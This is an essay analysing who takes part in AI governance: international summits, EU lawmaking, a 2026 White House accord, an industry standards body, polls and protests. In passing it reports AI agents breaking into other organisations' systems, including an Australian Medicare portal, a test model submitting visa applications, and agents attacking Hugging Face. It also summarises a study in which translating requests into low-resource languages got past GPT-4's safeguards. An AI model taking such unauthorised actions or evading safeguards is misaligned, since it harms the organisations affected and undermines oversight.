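In November 2023, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It limited the agenda to two risks from frontier models, misuse (such as help with building a biological weapon) and loss of control. In its introduction to the event, the government accepted that bias, discrimination and mass automation also mattered, but it thought existing international and domestic processes were better places to address them. It planned a small meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups that had already thought about frontier risks, so the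 choice of risks helped determine who was invited.

The published list had somewhat over a hundred governments, companies, universities and other organisations, but no trade unions. The Center for AI Safety and Open Philanthropy attended, but so did the AI Now Institute, which criticises the power of technology companies.

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised". The Trades Union Congress, the federation of most British unions, helped organise the letter. The signatories objected that the event was closed, concentrated on remote existential risks and let the makers of frontier systems help shape the rules. They wanted to discuss people who are fired by an algorithm, or refused a loan by one because of their postcode.

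The signatories blamed the summit's story of AI catastrophe for who was invited, and the guest list partly supports their claim. AI Now attended, so not every critic was excluded. But although the government invited researchers who study harm to workers, it invited no organisations run by workers.

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and also mentioned bias and privacy. A smaller group made a more specific commitment on the second day, when Sunak met friendly governments and company heads. They backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. China was not part of that plan.

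South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, and they added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official aims. The meeting was smaller than Bletchley, and the leaders met online. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the most demanding promise of the series. They agreed to set their own thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public were involved in assessing the risks, so a company could keep that promise by reporting that it had involved none of them.

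France organised its AI Action Summit in February 2025 around work, culture, innovation, trust and AI in the public interest. More than 1,000 people came from about 100 countries, and more than 10,000 had taken part in an online consultation beforehand. Unions had written letters from outside the UK summit in November 2023. At the French summit, Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, warned the delegates that AI could become "yet another engine of inequality".

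About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Amodei, who attended the summit, called it a "missed opportunity". Unions and campaigners had used the same phrase about Bletchley, which the unions had not attended.

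India called its summit in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit and gave it the motto of welfare and happiness for all. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the global South, and the Indian government counted hundreds of thousands of visitors to the summit and its exhibition. Attending gave visitors little influence. On the opening day, exhibitors complained that security staff had cleared them out of the hall before a visit by the prime minister, Narendra Modi.

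Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed the voluntary New Delhi declaration. AI companies separately promised to share aggregated statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages.

### Did wider invitations weaken safety?

Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, attendance grew enormously, while the companies went from promising to stop under certain conditions to promising statistics. Inviting more people probably made the official statements vaguer, because 60 governments share fewer beliefs than ten. But it is hard to see how it weakened the companies' promises, since union leaders and students did not negotiate those promises in Paris or New Delhi, and Britain turned down the Paris statement partly because it wanted more on security.

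Four summits are too few to separate the effect of the theme on who was invited from the effects of the host, diplomacy and the new American government. A host who wants investment will invite many businesses, whatever his views on extinction risk. Sunak hoped to make Britain the home of AI safety, Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and Modi wanted India to speak for the global South. Donald Trump had also returned to office three weeks before Paris, and his government wanted less regulation.

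The Seoul summit also doesn't fit the pattern well. Its hosts put inclusivity in the programme but held a smaller meeting, so changing the official theme did not by itself widen the guest list.

Whether the New Delhi promises were weaker also depends on whose safety they protect. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, for which developers have little training data. Trying several such languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Better testing in more languages would therefore help prevent misuse as well as help the people who speak them. Promising such testing is still a much smaller commitment than agreeing to withhold a dangerous model.

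### Two European consultations

Written consultations are cheaper to join than summits. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021 and accepted comments until August. Onur Bakiner's *Pluralistic Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Law* (2023) examines 302 of the responses, nearly all of them. The respondents had differing visions of AI. Companies and business associations made up the largest group, probably because many of them pay people to write such documents.

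Consultation responses show who took part, but they must be compared with the final law to see whether taking part helped. The Act that passed in 2024 contains three provisions that civil society groups had campaigned for and that the 2021 draft lacked: a right to complain to an authority, a right to an explanation of some decisions, and a duty on certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The groups got much of this through the European Parliament, whose members could amend the text and refuse to pass it. The written responses may have helped, but the outcome might have been different if the Commission alone had made the final decision.

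The consultation also closed more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, which became one of the most contested subjects in the negotiations. Lawmakers later added rules for these models without another open consultation on the same scale, so people who responded in 2021 had commented on a rather different law.

The Act left the details for those models to a code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply. Nearly 1,000 people joined the drafting process when it started in September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups, collected hundreds of written comments and published three drafts before the final version of July 2025.

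Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model providers had separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society participants mostly attended large online meetings, where they had little time to speak and could vote for one another's questions by clicking an emoji.

This difference has a basis in the Act. Article 56 allows the Commission's AI Office to invite model providers to "participate in" drawing up codes, whereas civil society, academics and others may "support the process". There were sensible reasons to talk to providers separately. They would have to carry out the measures, they knew what was technically possible, and a voluntary code that none of them signed would have been useless. Even with private access, Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

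The first draft of the code treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider, and some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final code requires companies to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more freedom to decide which are serious.

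The compulsory list ended up close to the one in the companies' own safety frameworks. This may be the result of the providers' workshops, the chairs' own expertise, or the law, which defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced models. One would need minutes of the workshops to tell.

### Lunch at the White House

American policy in the autumn of 2026 involved far fewer people. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax". OpenAI then halted GPT-6.1 Astra after a series of disclosures that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson responded by calling the heads of AI companies to the White House.

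About 20 executives and investors had lunch there on 29 September, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended but did not sign.

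The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

Görgen points out that no public authority receives those reports or can punish a company that ignores them. The text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* promises to give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but the public gets no right to see the audits that confidence would depend on. The accord therefore doesn't guarantee even the lowest degree of participation, which is being informed.

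The accord has some merits. Six companies, several of them bitter rivals, agreed to accept outside audits, and according to the accord it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. A larger meeting might have taken months to agree on anything. But the signatories then had months to ask other people what the auditors should look for.

On 3 December, US officials met the six companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January too. The White House named no other participants.

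With these dates, outsiders can at least check in January whether each company has an auditor. Some evaluators are also getting closer access. OpenAI has announced that it will allow some form of embedded evaluators, as thezvi notes in *AI #197*, but the companies still choose whom to let in.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes its four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the defence department, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Michael was once chief business officer of Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture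 capital firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded.

Kupor's old job does not prove that he agrees with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. But all four leaders are officials of one administration, and their backgrounds are in intelligence, law, defence and investment. Nobody was there to represent workers or people harmed by AI systems.

Austin notes that Ferguson's agency is investigating several of the companies that signed the accord. Fladgate reports that Ferguson was also "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. This may make him harder for the companies to capture than a regulator who depends on their goodwill.

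Trump's announcement gave the Force the job of coordinating the government's contact with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Unions were not mentioned, which is unusual given that many people expect AI to take their jobs. All of these groups can only be consulted, because the four officials make the decisions.

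The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the members commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Like the companies' frameworks, the list leaves out discrimination and employment.

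The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The leaders, who had just dealt with an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

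The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate investigations, act as the department's contact with the Force and advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Its members come from within the department. Its founding memorandum stresses misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, a framing that calls for prosecutors and the FBI.

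The president can choose who sits on a task force, but his administration has had more trouble getting other people to adopt its story. In late November, Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make the term "Super Intelligence" mandatory. He was angry that a presenter on Fox News, a channel friendly to him, kept saying "artificial", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

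### A regulator run by the companies

Before any of this, in July 2026, the US government was considering a stronger measure, an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokers' self-regulator. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expected industry and government to converge on a similar body, and warned that its value would depend on how it was designed.

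The White House drafted an executive order, but the process stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese report on an article in The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved. The account comes from unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the two executives, who both later signed the accord, had more influence over the plan than anyone who might have answered a public consultation.

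The three companies are now planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight and then designed a body of their own. SAFA would work on testing and incident reports and specify how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. It would also accredit auditors, so a body founded by AI companies would decide who is qualified to audit them.

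李 lists some of the people under discussion for leading roles, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, two former White House technology advisers and the investor David Friedberg. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, are possible scientific advisers. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. These people are mostly well qualified, but they come from government, investment and the AI safety community, so the selection looks very much like one that someone guided by the extinction and race stories would make.

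Developers outside SAFA may have reason to worry, because it would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the organisers do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models at first. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to competitors. Ferguson had a similar concern about antitrust exemptions, which he compared to "moat digging".

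FINRA is much stronger than the comparison with SAFA suggests. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine them or ban them from the industry, whereas a company that disliked SAFA's rules could apparently leave. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's bylaws also give public members more board seats than industry members.

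In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework of Public Regulation*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. The history of finance suggests that public oversight isn't always enough either. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market, but failed to stop his fraud before it collapsed in 2008.

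Australia has no part in SAFA and was not invited to the White House lunch, though it has an obvious interest in how fast companies must report incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

### Seats at the United Nations

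On 23 September, six days before the accord, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Five of the Council's fifteen members can veto its decisions, so its members do not participate equally, but they include governments that have no frontier developer and were not invited to the White House. Görgen objects that AI companies were asking these governments for rules while designing their own body to write those rules.

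The UN also has two newer bodies with a much wider membership, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who serve as individuals. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups, which the Assembly scheduled to begin in Geneva in July 2026.

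The panel has a broad membership, and it has still published a brief on the risks of misaligned AI agents, one of the dangers that worry AI companies. The brief covers the attack on Hugging Face. This is some evidence against the fear that a larger and more diverse group will discuss only present harms.

The panel cannot stop anything. The Assembly asked it for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and the Dialogue produces discussion. A country such as Kenya has the same vote in the Assembly as the United States, but no say in whether OpenAI releases a model.

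### The record side by side

| Event | Story invoked | Who decided | Who was consulted | Who was absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophe from frontier models | Governments, with company heads for the testing plan | Researchers and some civil society groups | Trade unions |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Governments; 16 companies for their own thresholds | A smaller group than at Bletchley | Any outsider with power over the thresholds |
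| Paris, 2025 | Growth and the public interest | Governments | Unions, campaigners and more than 10,000 people online | The US and Britain, among the signatories |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Development and shared benefits | Governments; companies for their own promises | Delegates from many countries | Ordinary visitors, from the drafting |
| Draft AI Act, 2021 | Trustworthy AI, with rules according to risk | European Parliament and member states | Anyone who wrote in, most often businesses | People without the time or staff to respond |
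| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Systemic risk from advanced models | Expert chairs and EU bodies; companies chose whether to sign | Nearly 1,000 participants | Civil society, from the providers' workshops |
| White House accord, 2026 | A race that America must win safely | Trump and six executives | Other executives and investors | Unions, campaigners and foreign governments |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | American leadership | Four officials | Companies; civil society groups, by promise | Unions, from the announced list |
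| SAFA, planned | Urgent need for common standards | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Possible leaders and advisers | Meta, many open-model developers and the public |
| UN panel and Dialogue, 2025–26 | Shared global risks and benefits | General Assembly, on membership and mandate | Scientists, governments and other groups | Anyone able to stop a release |

The column on consultation varies with the story much more than the column on decisions. Britain and France are rich democracies of similar size, but Britain planned a meeting about catastrophe and France planned one about work, culture and growth, and they invited noticeably different people. This modestly supports the claim that stories influence who is invited. In both cases, though, governments wrote the official texts and companies kept control of their models.

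The American case is evidence against overstating the influence of stories. The administration talked about winning the AI race both in July, when it was considering an independent regulator, and in September, when it settled for a voluntary accord. Since the story stayed the same, it can't explain why the plan changed. Opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang might explain it, although talk of a race may have made the president more willing to listen to them.

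The European Parliament had a vote, Meta could refuse to sign, and Huang's company sells the chips that other developers need. Each could hinder or block somebody else's decision. Unions had a better invitation to Paris than to Bletchley, but they had no such leverage at either summit. Showing that a story kept them out of Bletchley would also require knowing whom the British government considered inviting and why it decided against them, which governments seldom publish.

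## How predictions about AI bring the public into the debate

The prediction that AI could kill everyone helps a small group of specialists gain recognition as experts, but it also makes everyone an affected party. If a system built in San Francisco could kill people in Lagos and Leeds, people there have as much at stake as its engineers, which is a reason to give them a say. Protesters at a march in London on 21 November 2026 carried placards reading "AI is an extinction threat" and "Don't let AI decide your future", according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

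### The distraction claim

Critics worry that predictions of extinction will make people stop caring about those whom AI already harms. In June 2023, the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already suggested how this could happen, saying that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, even if the greatest risk lies elsewhere.

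*Big bang, low bar* responds to the editorial by arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This principle of risk management is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't settle whether discussing it makes people care less about discrimination or lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this with three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts, all about either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the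 style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely these were within ten years (likelihood), and how much they would matter if they happened (impact). The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. An adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

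| Judgement | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
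| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one effect in the lower rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if the headlines distracted people from immediate risks. That effect, a drop of 0.42 points in the second study, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves some attention. It did not recur in the larger third study, where the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4. A large distraction effect would probably have shown up there, but a small one might not have.

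In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The experiments measured people's opinions just after they read five headlines, but years of news coverage could have a different effect. Participants also did not have to choose between risks, since they could give every risk a ten. Hoes and Gilardi did not study people or organizations that must choose, such as a minister with limited time, a foundation with a fixed budget or a doctoral student looking for a thesis topic.

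### Officials and funders

The evidence about officials and funders is weaker, and most of it comes from 2023, when the extinction story first became prominent. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, privacy, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for algorithmic bias also rose after extinction became news.

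None of this suggests that the extinction story drew attention or money away from present harms. But ChatGPT had made people more interested in nearly everything about AI, so spending on present harms could have risen even if the extinction story was limiting it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had argued that the extinction story was a distraction, has since said publicly that he was wrong.

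Critics can still point to the Bletchley summit, where only one of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects such as fairness and civil rights, and to the EU's code of practice, whose drafters made large-scale discrimination an optional risk. In both cases officials gave priority to catastrophe, though possibly for legal or diplomatic reasons. In the United States, the two causes also suffered a setback together in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order and removed both its protections against discrimination and its requirements to report tests of powerful models.

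### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that most Americans do not respond very strongly to stories about extinction, whereas the distraction claim assumes that these stories are gripping. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers asked 1,063 people which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

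They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, unlike the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Each person saw each message 3.3 times on average (15 × 4 / 18), and the researchers worked out the messages' relative strength from how often people picked them as most or least compelling.

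Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health messages scored badly partly because of one message about AI as a therapist, so three messages may be too few to represent a theme.

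A ranking like this shows which messages are stronger than others, but even the top one may be weak. Respondents also predicted their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The most popular message might therefore produce more worry than action. The tests took place before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and an extinction message might do better now.

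Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers want the public to demand rules on AI, and they have a strategy to promote. However, they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to come last.

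Trippenbach and colleagues plan to recruit people through worries about jobs and children, then use public pressure to win audits, liability rules and tests before release, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could stall at something shallow, such as an age limit for chatbots. It could also mislead its supporters. Someone who joins to protect her job may find that she has helped pass a law on model testing that leaves her job as insecure as before. Other people would have chosen the campaign's aim for her, so campaigners ought to tell her what they are asking for and let her help decide it.

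### What Americans tell pollsters

American polls have found broad support for regulating AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, published the following April, 58% of respondents worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. In spring 2025, a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

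Gallup's question is better than asking only whether people want AI to be safe, because it includes a trade-off. But "more slowly" is vague about what people would give up. The question also combines safety with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about protecting their personal data.

Wording matters even more in polls about a pause. A commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or no superhuman AI at all. Only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". The 64% combines people who would accept superhuman AI if it were proven safe and controllable with people who never want it. Many respondents were probably also drawn to the word "safe" and put off by the word "unregulated".

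Support can be broad without being strong. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A politician can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold but few vote on, especially when its opponents are well funded. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, had raised more than $75 million by spring 2026.

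Views may have hardened since. Transformer also cites an NBC News poll in which AI had lower net favorability among voters than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency.

### Two petitions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI's dangers, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

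An open letter urging an end to the pursuit of superintelligence had more than 700 public figures among its signatories by the first day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts over 50,000 signatories and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

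The demand for public buy-in goes further than asking officials to listen to the public. It would give the public something like a veto, so scientists alone could not lift the ban. But the statement doesn't specify how to measure buy-in. A poll, a referendum and a vote in Congress could give three different answers, and people outside the United States might reasonably want to be asked too.

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came from inside the industry. All 1,134 people who had signed it at launch worked for companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows that 267 of them, almost a quarter, withheld their names. They may have feared for their careers or disliked publicity. Willison (2026) put the number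 of signatures at 1,324 by early August.

The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree with one another. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the letter's wording that "society at large may need the option to buy time". The signatories ask the government to prepare that option but give the public no part in deciding when to use it.

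Amodei signed this letter and OpenAI welcomed its aim, so it was not a revolt of employees against their managers. A petition that chief executives support is likely to reach Washington quickly, but it is unlikely to include demands they strongly oppose, such as a public veto.

### Who marches

Far fewer people demonstrate against AI than sign petitions. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026), a group that wants to halt frontier development, called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes such numbers as tiny compared with London's protests for other causes. In November, the city's marchers again numbered in the hundreds.

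Protests in San Francisco, where several frontier developers have their offices, did not grow between March and November, although during that time AI agents attacked companies and insiders warned of human extinction on national television and in the press. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) counted nearly 200 people in March, including academics and former employees of AI companies. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen in September. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, a Greek report, counted about 150 outside OpenAI on 14 November, demanding a treaty between the United States and China.

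Transformer's reporter described the March protesters as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". This is one observer's impression of one crowd, and nobody seems to have surveyed the marchers. But the signs she saw included jokes about graphics chips and Sam Altman's candour, which would mean little to a passer-by. She blames this on the insularity of the AI safety field, which for years preferred private meetings with officials to public campaigns, partly because it feared that publicity would start a race.

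Many of these marchers share a fear of extinction. Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes three men at the November march in London, aged 24, 33 and 60, and all of them mentioned it. This is compatible with the message tests, because a message that doesn't move most people can still persuade a few to march.

A story with such high stakes can also lead to harm when its believers see no peaceful way to influence events. In April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer, had written about existential risk and posted in PauseAI's online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. One arrest cannot show that the story caused the attack, but the attack is a reason to take the lack of peaceful outlets seriously.

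Some organisers are trying to build a wider coalition. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on Americans to walk out on 20 October 2026. Its listed partners included the nurses' union National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. The call says that "the people", rather than technology executives, should determine AI's future, and it also quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans. Nurses have other reasons to join, such as hospital software that overrules them. The partner list doesn't show how many of these groups' members walked out, but it includes the kind of organisation that was missing from Bletchley.

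### New York holds a hearing

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council publicly questioned AI companies. Three former employees warned the council about the industry: Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI. Officials from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified.

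The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI received a subpoena and still stayed away. If Menin's account is right, three of the richest AI companies changed their plans because an elected body could subpoena them, a legal power marchers do not have.

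Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, replied that she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of those levels was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged, because any figure would have been a guess. Dwyer also told the council that developers should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep those models under control. This gave the public a standard to hold OpenAI to, but nobody at the hearing had the power to decide whether OpenAI's next model meets it.

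Menin also asked why the public should agree with Altman that the world should accept "bad things" in return for AI's benefits. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that OpenAI wanted as many people as possible to have the technology. In this exchange, OpenAI had to defend the trade-off to elected representatives, which it does not have to do in an interview with a journalist.

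The hearing had 14 panels and dozens of speakers, but the press focused on former insiders and companies. That is understandable, because Coxon had seen things that a teacher from Queens had not. It also means that even at a public hearing about extinction, people who had built the technology got the most attention.

### Being heard and deciding

At the time, the council was considering several bills that would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for AI systems in the city, reward whistleblowers with part of the fines, and create a "kill switch" run by the city. It does not appear to have passed any of them by the end of November. That month it voted 44 to 5 for a different measure by Menin, which bans businesses from using personal data to charge customers different prices. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics'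 With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* reports that she defended it as consumer protection, without appealing to transformative AI.

On 28 October, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bans chatbots from, among other things, claiming to be real people or encouraging secrecy when they talk with children. The message tests would lead one to expect a law about children. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) mentions growing warnings of existential risk at the time, but also that Hochul was campaigning for re-election. Coxon's testimony cannot explain why legislators supported the bill, since *New York still needs more AI regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) lists it among those that had already passed and awaited Hochul's signature.

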